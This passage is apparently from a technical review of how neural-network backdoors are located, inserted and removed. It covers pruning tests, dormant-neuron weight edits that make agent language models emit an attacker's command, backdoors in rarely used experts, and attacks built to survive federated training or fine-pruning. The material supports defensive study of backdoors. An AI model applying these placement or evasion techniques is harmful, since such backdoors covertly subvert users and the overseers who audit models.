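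The most informative control for the tickets would be to set the weights that the mask keeps to zero in the original backdoored network, then measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy without retraining. If the attack success rate collapsed but clean accuracy didn't, the ticket would be necessary for the backdoor but not for the clean task.

Deleting any 1% of the weights may do some damage, so the comparison should include random masks that delete the same number of weights from each layer. Chen and colleagues found no winning Trojan ticket when they searched with random pruning. This rules out the idea that any sufficiently sparse network would show the effect, but it doesn't test what happens when randomly chosen weights are removed from the backdoored network.

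Overlap also needs a baseline. One could find a ticket for the clean task by the same method and count the weights it shares with the backdoor ticket. In a network with 270,000 weights, two unrelated tickets of 1%, or 2,700 weights each, would share about 27 by chance. A much larger overlap would mean that the two tasks tend to use the same weights, and a smaller one that they tend to use different weights. The clean ticket has to be small, because a subnetwork with nearly all the weights would overlap heavily with any other.

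### Removal tests in language models

Some of these tests now exist for language models. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched backdoored 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 for two subnetworks at once: a large clean one that should answer normally even when the trigger is present, and a small "backdoor circuit" that should produce the attacker's output on its own.

Each neuron had an adjustable score for each subnetwork and was kept in that subnetwork if its score passed a threshold. Gradient descent adjusted the scores on 100 examples while the model's weights stayed fixed. Penalties favored few deletions from the clean subnetwork, a small backdoor circuit and little overlap between the two. Because the weights don't change, this method describes the backdoored model more directly than repeated retraining does.

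In one attack, a nonsense phrase made the model refuse to answer. Deleting 0.42% of Llama's neurons lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on prompts like those in training and to 0.4% on prompts from another dataset. Scores on three general tests changed by less than 2 points. However, answers to ordinary prompts from the training dataset matched the reference texts less closely, with the match falling from 80.2% to 72.1%. In Qwen, deleting 0.18% of the neurons lowered the attack success rate from 98.8% to 1.2%.

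Removing neurons worked less well when the trigger was a style. Yu and colleagues trained Llama to misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry. Deleting 0.14% of its neurons left an attack success rate of 15.2% on the training dataset and 30.1% on another. A poetic style probably involves many more of the model's normal language features than a fixed nonsense phrase does.

The backdoor circuit passed the sufficiency test for the refusal attack. Llama with 1.7% of its neurons and Qwen with 6.8% each refused every triggered prompt and almost no clean ones.

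In Yu and colleagues' results, the neurons that suffice for the backdoor are mostly different from the ones whose removal disables it. The clean subnetwork and the backdoor circuit share 1.70% of Llama's neurons. This is practically the whole circuit, so nearly all of it remains in a subnetwork where the backdoor no longer works. Allowing for rounding, at most about an eighth of the deleted neurons can belong to the circuit. Yu and colleagues nevertheless treat the deleted neurons and the circuit as the same thing and describe the circuit as "orthogonal" to normal abilities, which these figures contradict.

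This is possible because a circuit on its own has no normal answer to override, whereas in the full model the trigger may need extra neurons to override one. The large overlap also doesn't prove that the two tasks share neurons, since the clean subnetwork contains 99.58% of the model and would overlap almost completely with any circuit.

The removal result is still good evidence that a model can contain a few neurons that the backdoor needs and general abilities don't. Because the search selected for exactly this combination of effects, the neurons may be active on clean text and may not be the only such set. An attack success rate of zero alone would not have been enough evidence. When Yu and colleagues left out the technique that forces every neuron to be fully on or off during the search, the resulting mask also brought the rate to 0%, but the model could no longer solve any of the school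 mathematics problems in one test.

They had also added these backdoors to finished models by fine-tuning small LoRA adapters, which may make a backdoor easier to separate from the rest of the network. Some defences assume that backdoors can be separated in general. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) uses one mask to keep the parts of the network that are critical to the clean task and an inverse mask to keep the remaining parts, then searches for possible triggers using only the remaining parts. A backdoor that relies on the critical parts would be hard to find this way.

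Larger components, such as attention heads, can be necessary to a backdoor without each holding a separate share of it. Attention heads pass information from one token to another in a language model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled one head at a time in the layers most important to a backdoor, by making it attend equally to all tokens. The attack success rate fell by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the head and the trigger. If several heads each account for about half of the backdoor, their shares add up to more than the whole, so the heads must depend on one another.

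*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a backdoor with a clean task and included chance baselines. The study used the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers added harmless triggers during the original training. Each trigger consists of three Latin words and switches the output from English to French or German.

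Lasnier and colleagues looked for the heads that matter for a trigger by giving the model a fake trigger of the same length as the real one. They then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. They found the heads for ordinary language choice in the same way, using English text instead of the fake trigger and French or German text instead of the real one. They kept the ten most important heads from each search.

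The two lists shared three to six of their ten heads, depending on the model and language. Their Jaccard overlap (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.18 to 0.43, while it would be below 0.01 for random lists.

Lasnier and colleagues then deleted the shared heads and, for comparison, equal numbers of random heads. For German, deleting the shared heads made the correct text harder to predict than deleting random ones did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so the trigger and the clean task both depended on these heads. For French, deletion had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they can produce it in other ways. Heads that both tasks use may therefore not be necessary for either.

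The attacker chose fluent French or German as the output, which the models already had to produce for ordinary users. A backdoor that requires an unusual output might share fewer heads with clean tasks. The models also have to recognize the Latin words before they can switch language. They do this within the first quarter of their layers, mostly before the layers that contain the heads in this comparison.

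## Can a backdoor be placed in parts of a network that clean data leaves unused?

A backdoor can be placed in parts of a network that clean data leaves unused if someone can edit the network's weights. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker supplies examples and gradient descent determines which weights change. An employee with access to a finished model, or someone who modifies a public model and republishes it, can choose which weights to change. If such an edit succeeds, it shows that the network had parts an attacker could take over without much harm to the clean task, but not that poisoned training would have put the backdoor there.

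### Early edits to image classifiers

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a narrow strip of a finished network, usually one channel per layer, with a tiny network that responds to the trigger. In VGG-16, a wide image classifier, the strip made up less than 0.05% of the network's capacity. The median attack success rate was above 99% for every architecture, but the cost in clean accuracy varied widely:

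| Network | Median loss on CIFAR-10 (points) | Median loss on ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.64 | not tested |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 3.45 | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.37 | 13.56 |

Qi and colleagues chose the strip arbitrarily, without checking whether clean images used it. The losses therefore estimate how much an arbitrary strip contributes to the clean task. It contributes little in a wide network and a lot in the compact MobileNet-V2, as the capacity explanation would predict. But a small loss doesn't mean that the strip was idle, because it may have been active on every clean image while other channels computed much the same thing.

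Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, inserted backdoors into trained classifiers by changing the weights by hand, without poisoned data. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images across four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points at most. Disabling any one of about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network also reduced accuracy by less than 5%. This doesn't mean those filters could all be removed together, because some may compensate for the loss of others.

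The handcrafted backdoors mostly survived fine-pruning. When Hong and colleagues pruned the least active filters of the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%, the attack success rate was still between 81% and 96%. These backdoors can't have depended heavily on filters that clean images don't activate, so an attacker can place a backdoor in filters that clean images do activate.

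### Seven neurons in a language model

The main current study is Microsoft's *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers edited language models that work as agents, meaning that software carries out the commands they write. The trigger was either a phrase in the user's request or an ordinary string encountered during the task. The attacker's target output was a short, harmless test command.

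All the edits were in the last feed-forward layer, the final block of neurons before the model chooses its next token. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in this layer were enough. The results for triggers that came up during the task were:

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate | Change on benign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
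| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the edited model gives every possible next token the same probability as before. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, a shift to 53% and 47% produces a divergence of about 0.002, and a shift to 60% and 40% produces about 0.02. The table gives averages, so the edit may have changed a few predictions much more. None of the benign test contexts produced the attacker's command.

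The edited Qwen models also kept most of their ability on ordinary tasks. With either kind of trigger, the edited model completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the difference could be due to chance. On two sets of competition math problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 4.2 percentage points.

The lower success rate for Qwen doesn't show that larger models are harder to edit, because the two models come from different developers and were tested with different triggers. The rates measure how often a model predicts the whole command in recorded contexts, not how often a freely acting agent would carry it out. Zeng and colleagues say that tests with freely acting agents are still needed to show whether the results extend to complete attacks.

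The backdoor also depends on neurons that were not edited, because earlier layers have to help recognize the trigger. Zeng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the signals that enter the last feed-forward layer of the unedited models. These classifiers distinguished contexts containing the trigger from others with more than 96% accuracy. The surrounding text helped somewhat, since classifiers trained only on the text before the trigger also did better than chance. Still, the earlier layers of the unedited models already represented much of the necessary information. A backdoor can therefore produce its output with idle neurons while relying on active ones to recognize its trigger, so it needs more of the network than the seven edited neurons.

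### What "dormant" means in this study

Liu and colleagues required dormant neurons to have zero output on clean inputs. Zeng and colleagues instead call a set of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on benign text. The different definition makes sense because the neurons in their model use a smooth function instead of a ReLU, so their output is rarely exactly zero.

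A neuron can be dormant under one definition but not the other. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on every clean sentence and adds 3 points to the score of every possible next token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so deleting the neuron doesn't change them. The neuron is dormant by Zeng and colleagues' definition, but not by the older one.

By their definition, the models have many more dormant neurons than the edits needed. Switching off 128 neurons at once in the last feed-forward layer of Nemotron or Qwen produced an average KL divergence below 0.001. If κ is the average divergence, the average amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others is at most

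√(κ/2),

which is about 2.2 percentage points for κ = 0.001. Zeng and colleagues use the same formula to bound the effect of the edit itself. Under their assumptions, the average change on the benign contexts covered by the theorem is at most √(κ/2) + ε. The first term is the cost of losing what the neurons did before, and ε is the disturbance from what they do now, which can in theory be as small as the attacker likes. Dormancy matters because it keeps the first term small.

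Whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on the text used to measure it. Zeng and colleagues caution that a neuron may appear dormant on short prompts but become active in longer contexts or when the model works as an agent. They also don't establish whether pruning removes the edit. The neurons are candidates for pruning because they had little effect on benign predictions, but a given pruning rule might still miss them.

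The edits leave traces in the weights. A detector that looked for unusual neurons, without access to the original model, flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The edited models were all variants of three originals, and the test covered only this family of edits. The false-positive rate would also be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 were edited, the detector would flag about 97 clean models for every edited model on the site.

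### Rarely used experts and rarely updated weights

In mixture-of-experts language models, whole blocks of neurons can be idle. Each layer contains several of these blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into experts that a model rarely used for a particular task, leaving the router unchanged. The attack success rate was above 98% in most of their tests on three models, with little effect on clean performance. When they disabled the two altered experts on triggered inputs, the attack success rate fell from at least 98% to zero. Disabling two other experts had no such effect.

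The experts were necessary to the finished backdoor, but their idleness was not. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with experts chosen in other ways. These were the success rates when the backdoor made the model insult the user:

| Experts altered | Mixtral | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Medium use | 96.2% | 74.7% |
| Most used | 84.5% | 94.7% |
| Random | 80.8% | 95.3% |

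On a task of sorting news stories by topic, the most used experts gave 100% and 97.2%. Choosing idle experts therefore often made the attack more reliable, but the quality of ordinary answers was similar whichever experts Wang and colleagues altered. The attack also trained parts of the model outside the experts, which may help explain why the choice of experts mattered little.

An expert that is rarely used on one task may be heavily used on another. In OLMoE, two altered experts handled only about 4% and 10% of tokens on the attacked task. When the model summarized conversations, they handled 72% and 55% of tokens, more than any other expert in their layer. The summaries were still about as good as those of a comparison model without the backdoor. Removing the experts that were rarely used on the attacked task eliminated the backdoor but badly damaged performance on unrelated tasks.

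An attacker can also target weights that clean training rarely changes. In federated learning, honest users keep training the shared model after the attacker has left, and their updates gradually erase a backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) confined the attack to weights that honest users were unlikely to change much. In a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds of training after the attack. With the ordinary attack, it fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. These weights aren't necessarily unused, though. Training also leaves a weight mostly unchanged if it already has a good value, and changing it could then harm the clean task.

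### From deliberate edits to ordinary poisoning

These results are good evidence that modern models have idle capacity that an attacker can use. The Microsoft study is the most direct, because it first measured how little a set of neurons contributed on benign text and then made those neurons produce the attacker's output. But someone who edits weights can look for idle neurons, whereas gradient descent adjusts any weight whose change reduces the training error and isn't generally biased toward neurons that clean data doesn't need.

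Poisoned training can't directly change a ReLU neuron that is inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, but someone with access to the weights can. Training could change the neurons in the Microsoft study. When Zeng and colleagues let gradient descent change only the selected neurons, starting from their original weights, the attack success rate reached 77.8% to 97.9% on new tasks in Qwen and Nemotron. Training can therefore put a backdoor into such neurons when it can't change anything else. But ordinary poisoning can change many other weights, including those of neurons that already respond to part of the trigger.

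Whether a backdoor can be placed in unused neurons also depends on when it is introduced. Zeng and colleagues identified dormant neurons in a finished model. When a network learns the clean task and the backdoor together from random starting weights, it does not yet have a finished clean solution, so there is no fixed set of neurons that such a solution leaves unused.

Two of the studies above also tested ordinary attacks, and the results count against the idea that poisoning relies mainly on unused parts of the network. If the ordinary federated attack had mostly changed weights that clean training leaves alone, the backdoor should not have disappeared within 24 rounds, and restricting the attack to those weights should have made little difference. This evidence is indirect, because changes elsewhere in the model may have helped remove the backdoor.

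Hong and colleagues also applied fine-pruning to networks that they had backdoored by poisoning. The attacks still succeeded 69% to 98% of the time, so none of the backdoors depended mainly on the least active filters in the last convolutional layer. They also measured how sharply a network's error rises when its weights change. This sharpness was similar for clean and triggered images in poisoned networks, but in handcrafted ones it was 1.5 to 100 times smaller for triggered images than for clean images. Deliberate edits and poisoning can thus produce the same behaviour in networks that differ internally.

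Researchers could test directly whether ordinary poisoning uses the idle capacity that deliberate edits exploit. They would first identify a model's dormant neurons, then fine-tune all the weights of one copy on poisoned data and of another on the same number of harmless new examples. Poisoning would have used the idle capacity if the dormant neurons changed much more in the poisoned copy than in the other, and if restoring their original weights removed the backdoor.

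## Do triggers and clean features use the same neurons?

Editing a network's weights by hand shows where a backdoor can go. To learn where ordinary poisoning puts it, researchers test whether the trigger, the clean task or both depend on each neuron in a backdoored network. They use several tests, which can give different results for the same neuron.

### Activity and effect

The oldest method, which Liu and colleagues used for pruning, is a neuron's mean activation on clean inputs:

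*m*ᵢ = E[*a*ᵢ(*x*)]

Here *a*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of neuron *i* on a clean image *x*, and E is the average over many such images. This measure uses no triggered images, so it can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to the trigger from one that responds to nothing.

A researcher who has the trigger can measure the response to it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a measure from earlier work on pruning, the trigger-activated change (TAC):

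TACᵢ = E[*a*ᵢ(*x*′) − *a*ᵢ(*x*)]

Here *x*′ is the same image with the trigger. A large positive value means the trigger makes the neuron more active, and a negative value means the trigger suppresses it. Averaging over images makes sense because the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons in different images.

Both measures describe activity, but an active neuron can have little effect on the output, for example if its outgoing weights are small. To measure the effect, one can delete the neuron and see how much worse the network does. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, define two quantities for each filter, the clean loss change (CLC) and the backdoor loss change (BLC):

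CLC = E[ℓ(*f*₋ᵢ(*x*), *y*)] − E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

BLC = E[ℓ(*f*₋ᵢ(*x*′), *t*)] − E[ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*)]

In these formulas, *f* is the full network, *f*₋ᵢ is the network without filter *i*, *y* is the true label and *t* is the attacker's label. The loss ℓ for one image is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the label used in the loss. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of 95%, and a loss of 2.30 to 10%. Deleting a filter harms the clean task if its CLC is positive, and weakens the backdoor if its BLC is positive.

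The exact calculation is slow because it requires a separate run through the test images for every filter, and ResNet-18, a common image network, has nearly 4,000 in its main layers. For one part of their defence, Li, Jiang and Yi therefore estimate the CLC as minus the product of a filter's weights and their gradients. This assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weights are reduced to zero. After training, gradients can be close to zero even for important filters, so the estimate may be far too small.

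### Four filters

Suppose a network has a clean loss of 0.20 and a backdoor loss of 0.05. Deleting one filter at a time gives these invented results:

| Filter | Clean loss after deletion | CLC | Backdoor loss after deletion | BLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| Redundant | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

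The same filters might have these activations:

| Filter | Mean activation, clean images | Mean activation, triggered images | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.02 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Clean | 1.50 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| Shared | 1.40 | 4.00 | 2.60 |
| Redundant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The shared filter's activation on clean images is similar to the clean filter's, so a defence that deletes dormant neurons would leave it in place. Its TAC is similar to the backdoor filter's, but deleting it for that reason would raise the clean loss from 0.20 to 0.80, which corresponds to a fall in the probability of the correct label from 82% to 45%. The backdoor filter and the redundant filter also have similar activation on clean images, although only the backdoor filter matters to the attack.

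The loss changes identify all four filters correctly only if the threshold is well chosen. With a threshold of 0.05, one filter counts as shared, which is correct. With a threshold of zero, three do, because the backdoor filter and the clean filter each show a change of 0.01 on its minor task. With a threshold of 0.65, none do, because the shared filter's CLC is only 0.60.

Loss changes can also miss a kind of sharing that TAC detects. The patch silences the fur neuron described earlier, so on triggered images its output is already zero. Deleting it changes nothing on those images, and its BLC is zero. The neuron therefore counts as purely clean by loss changes, even though the backdoor works by switching it off and its TAC would be strongly negative.

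Deleting filters one at a time also makes two filters look redundant if each can carry the backdoor alone.

### Shared filters in backdoored image networks

Li, Jiang and Yi plotted the CLC against the BLC for filters in shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor. The triggers included fixed patches, a faint image blended over the whole photograph, patterns that change with each image and slight warping. In one attack, the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. Some filters had positive values on both axes, so deleting them harmed both tasks.

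*Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) shows the same kind of plot for all four blocks of layers in one backdoored ResNet-18, but doesn't name the attack. It also reports that some filters raised both losses and that removing a backdoor often reduces clean accuracy.

These are the most direct measurements of shared neurons in image networks, and they contradict the view that each filter serves either the clean task or the backdoor task, but not both. Neither paper counts the shared filters, so the measurements don't show how common sharing is. Li, Jiang and Yi propose two thresholds for sorting filters into backdoor, clean, hybrid and redundant, but they give no values for the thresholds, and their plots divide the filters at zero.

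Counting a filter as shared whenever deleting it raises both losses exaggerates the number of shared filters, because deleting even a useless filter slightly raises or lowers each loss. If the two changes were independent, a quarter of useless filters would appear to serve both tasks. Only filters whose deletion clearly raises both losses are good evidence of sharing.

Adding up the changes for several filters wouldn't solve the problem because, as Li, Yu and Yi point out, the effect of deleting many filters together isn't the sum of their separate effects. Filters in different layers may also carry the same signal. ResNet-18 has residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so a signal can stay in the same channel from one block to the next. In the last two residual blocks of a backdoored network, the trigger activated almost exactly the same channels. A count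 over all layers would include such a channel more than once.

The connections between filters also suggest that the backdoor and clean tasks are partly separate. Li, Yu and Yi measured how strongly each filter is connected to the filters in the layer before it, by the size of the weights between them. They found that backdoor filters had strong connections to other backdoor filters, while clean filters had only weak connections to them. They illustrate this pattern with a diagram and don't say how consistent it is. If it holds generally, the trigger's signal travels through part of the network on its own path.

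Li, Jiang and Yi also found that most backdoor filters had larger weights overall than clean filters with the same CLC. Because of weight decay, a filter with large weights should matter to some task, and they attribute the extra weight to the trigger. For example, suppose the weights a filter uses for the clean task have length 3 and the rest, used for the backdoor, have length 4. The whole filter then has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, but deleting it harms the clean task only as much as deleting a clean filter of length 3 would.

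### How far the measures agree

Li, Yu and Yi compared several pruning defences on the last convolutional layer of a backdoored ResNet-18, which has 512 filters. Fine-pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues, selected 88 dormant filters, none of which was a potential backdoor filter according to the BLC. Two later methods selected 33 filters each and found backdoor filters, but one missed those with the largest BLC and the other included some clean filters. Li, Yu and Yi's own method selected 136 filters, including those with the largest BLC and some clean ones.

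The result for the 88 dormant filters is evidence against the location claim, which predicts that backdoor filters should be among them. But it comes from one network, and the BLC would miss dormant filters that can replace one another. The result also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' own experiments, in which deleting dormant neurons from the last convolutional layer removed or weakened all three backdoors.

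Iwahana and colleagues instead compared five defences against the TAC. They ranked the neurons in the layer just before the classification layer by TAC and calculated what share of the top few percent each defence had also selected. The defences select neurons based on inactivity on clean data, large weights, sensitivity to small disturbances, or changes that occur when the network unlearns the clean task. Their choices often matched the TAC poorly. One of the unlearning methods, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, did relatively well among the top neurons on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, but poorly on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

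Such comparisons need a baseline. Two random selections of 51 neurons from a layer of 512 would share about five, so a 10% match is no better than chance. A poor match doesn't prove that the defence chose the wrong neurons, because the TAC shows which neurons react to the trigger, and some of those may have little influence on the label.

### Overlap near the output

We should expect some overlap in the last layers, whatever the trigger looks like. A real airplane and a dog with the white patch must both score higher for "airplane" than for any other class. The network calculates that score with the same weights for both images, so the two signals must meet there, if not earlier.

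A small example shows how this affects the neurons in the layer before. Suppose that layer has three neurons, and for each one we take its weight for "airplane" minus its weight for "dog":

- Neuron 1 responds to wings, and the difference is 2.
- Neuron 2 responds to grass, and the difference is 0.
- Neuron 3 responds only to the patch, and the difference is 1.

For a photograph of a dog, "airplane" trails "dog" by 5 points, which the trigger has to make up by changing the outputs of the three neurons. It could raise the output of neuron 3 alone by 5. But the smallest total change, measured as the length of the vector of changes, raises neuron 1 by 2 and neuron 3 by 1. Multiplying each change by the neuron's weight gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This change has length √5, or about 2.2, compared with 5 for neuron 3 alone. It is smaller because neuron 1, the wing neuron, already has a large weight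 for "airplane". Training could still give neuron 3 a larger weight and leave neuron 1 alone. The trigger and the clean features therefore have to overlap in the final score, but are only likely to overlap in the neurons just before it.

Iwahana and colleagues calculate the smallest change of this kind for a whole network. For each class *k*, they look for the shortest vector *s* that satisfies

(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · (*s* + *h*) ≥ 0

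for every other class *j* and every clean image in a sample, where *w*ₖ holds the final weights for class *k* and *h* holds the image's activations in the layer before. Adding *s* to the activations is then enough to give every image the label *k*. They needed no triggered images for this, but in their CIFAR-10 networks the result for the attacker's class closely resembled the actual TAC. Real triggers thus seem to change the last layer in roughly the most efficient way.

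This doesn't prove that the trigger uses the same neurons as clean airplane images, because the poisoned examples also helped train the final weights. A neuron that responds only to the patch would also have a large weight for "airplane" and would appear in both vectors.

The lengths of these vectors suggest that the trigger reaches the attacker's class partly by a route separate from that class's ordinary features. For six attacks on CIFAR-10, the vector for the attacker's class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over all classes, while the next shortest was never more than 0.55 below average. In a network without a backdoor, the shortest vector was 1.48 standard deviations below average. If the trigger only produced the ordinary features of an airplane, the attacker's class should not be so much easier to reach than the others.

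### Triggered images and the target class

Another approach compares whole patterns of activity instead of single neurons. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, ask how similar a triggered image is, inside the network, to clean images of the target class:

1. Record the activations of clean images from the target class in a chosen layer.
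2. Find a mask *v*, with a number between 0 and 1 for each activation, such that the network still recognizes the class from the masked activations but fails with what the mask removes. The masked activations are the class's intrinsic features.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between a triggered image's activations and the intrinsic features of each clean image, replace negative values with zero and take the average.

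As a formula,

overlap = E[max(0, cos(*h*(*x*′), *v* ⊙ *h*(*z*)))]

where *h* gives the activations, *z* is a clean image from the target class and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The cosine is 1 if two patterns have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Yang and colleagues report that triggers are in general only weakly correlated with the target class's intrinsic features, and that the correlation depends on the layer. They also built a trigger that should overlap as much as possible. The target class was "dog", and the trigger was a random piece of a dog's face blended into each image. At higher blend ratios the piece was more visible. To compare triggered images with clean dogs, they applied the mask to the triggered images:

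| Blend ratio | Overlap, triggered images and clean dogs | Overlap among clean dogs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 97.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 100.0% |

At the highest ratio, triggered images were almost as similar to clean dog images as clean dog images were to one another. At the lowest ratio, the overlap was much smaller, but the attack still worked 88% of the time. So a trigger can share many features with the target class, but it doesn't need to for the attack to work.

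Even an overlap of 0.40 may overstate what the trigger contributes, because cats and dogs both have fur and four legs, and Yang and colleagues found significant correlations between the features of different classes. Measuring the overlap for the same images without the trigger would show how much of the 0.40 is unrelated to it.

Their detection results also count against the idea that overlap simply increases towards the output. Their detector searches for an input that strongly favours one class while avoiding that class's intrinsic features, which works only if the backdoor relies at least partly on other features. For a patch backdoor in ResNet-18, it succeeded in 74% of trials when they separated the features at the ninth convolutional layer, 88% at the thirteenth and 96% at the last. The trigger may be easier to separate from the class's features in late layers, or the mask may simply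 work better there because early layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share.

### Features that several backdoors share

Different backdoors can also share internal features with each other, which is a separate question from whether a backdoor shares features with clean tasks.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied this question with sparse autoencoders in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and listed the ten features whose activity differed most between the two.

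They did this for three backdoors: one made the model answer harmful requests, one made it useless without a password, and one made it print a threatening sentence. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Lists drawn at random from about 65,000 features would almost never share even one. Models fine-tuned on harmless data would be a fairer baseline than random lists, since some features may shift whatever the model learns.

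Mahmoud and colleagues then changed the five features directly, including in backdoors they hadn't used to find the features. Suppressing one feature lowered the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that caused errors in sentiment classification and by 79% for one that made the model give dangerous advice to users in certain countries. Amplifying another feature produced the sentiment errors on 89% of prompts without a trigger. For a backdoor inserted by editing weights, changing the most effective of the five features lowered the success rate by only 42%.

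Two backdoors could share a feature that ordinary text never activates, or one that the model also uses on ordinary text, such as a feature for switching from one way of answering to another. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features play a role of this kind but say that it remains unclear. They blocked the shared features during training, which prevented most backdoors from forming but worked less well against those that made the model refuse requests. They think this is because refusal overlaps with the model's ordinary safety and instruction-following mechanisms, much as the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models shared attention heads with ordinary language choice.

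### What changes the amount of sharing

The location of backdoor neurons depends on the trigger. Li, Yu and Yi pruned only the last two blocks of ResNet-18 for most attacks, but all four blocks for the blended-image and warping attacks. The triggers in these two attacks cover the whole image and, according to Li, Yu and Yi, produce more backdoor neurons in shallow layers. Early filters also matter for nearly every clean image, and Li, Jiang and Yi note that hybrid filters in the first convolutional layer may be critical to the clean task.

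Sharing also seems to vary between triggers within the same layer. Iwahana and colleagues tried deleting a fifth of the neurons, chosen with their estimate of the TAC. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was at least 98.8% before the deletion. Afterwards the results were:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower patch | 4.9 | 37.7% |
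| Small sunflower, transparent background | 3.7 | 69.9% |
| Blended image | 4.3 | 43.6% |
| Warping | 1.0 | 37.0% |
| Different pattern for each image | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Learned invisible pattern | 4.0 | 87.6% |

For the trigger that differs from image to image, the deleted neurons were essential to the backdoor but hardly mattered to the clean task. For the sunflower patch, deleting neurons lowered clean accuracy by almost 5 points and still left more than a third of the attack. With the same patch on traffic signs, deletion cut the attack success rate to 0.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. The amount of neuron sharing therefore can't depend on the trigger alone.

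These figures are only indirect evidence, because the estimate may have picked the wrong neurons in some networks. A useful comparison would be the clean accuracy lost by deleting a random fifth of the layer.

The poison rate may matter as well. Li, Jiang and Yi tested their defence, which normally deletes 30 filters, on CIFAR-10 networks with a patch backdoor and different numbers of poisoned images:

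| Poisoned images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92.4% | 85.8% | 10.4% |
| 500 | 92.5% | 88.3% | 3.3% |
| 2,500 | 92.6% | 92.2% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 92.4% | 92.1% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 88.3% | 1.3% |

Removing most of the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points with 250 poisoned images, by less than half a point with 2,500 or 5,000, and by 1.7 points with 10,000. The paper's explanation is that backdoor neurons blend in with clean ones when the poison rate is 1% or less. If so, much of the evidence on shared neurons would understate how much sharing occurs in attacks with little poison, because many laboratory tests, including most in the paper, poison 10% of the training set. But a weaker backdoor may also leave fainter traces in the weights, causing the defence to delete clean filters by mistake. Measuring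 the CLC and the BLC at each poison rate would help distinguish these explanations.

The result also depends on the unit that researchers delete. A filter in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 contains 4,608 weights. Li, Jiang and Yi assume that each weight in a hybrid filter serves only one of the two tasks, so by their account the tasks can share a filter without sharing any weights. Deleting whole filters can't test that assumption, because deleting a hybrid filter raises the loss on both tasks whether they use the same weights or different ones.

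## Why does pruning remove some backdoors and miss others?

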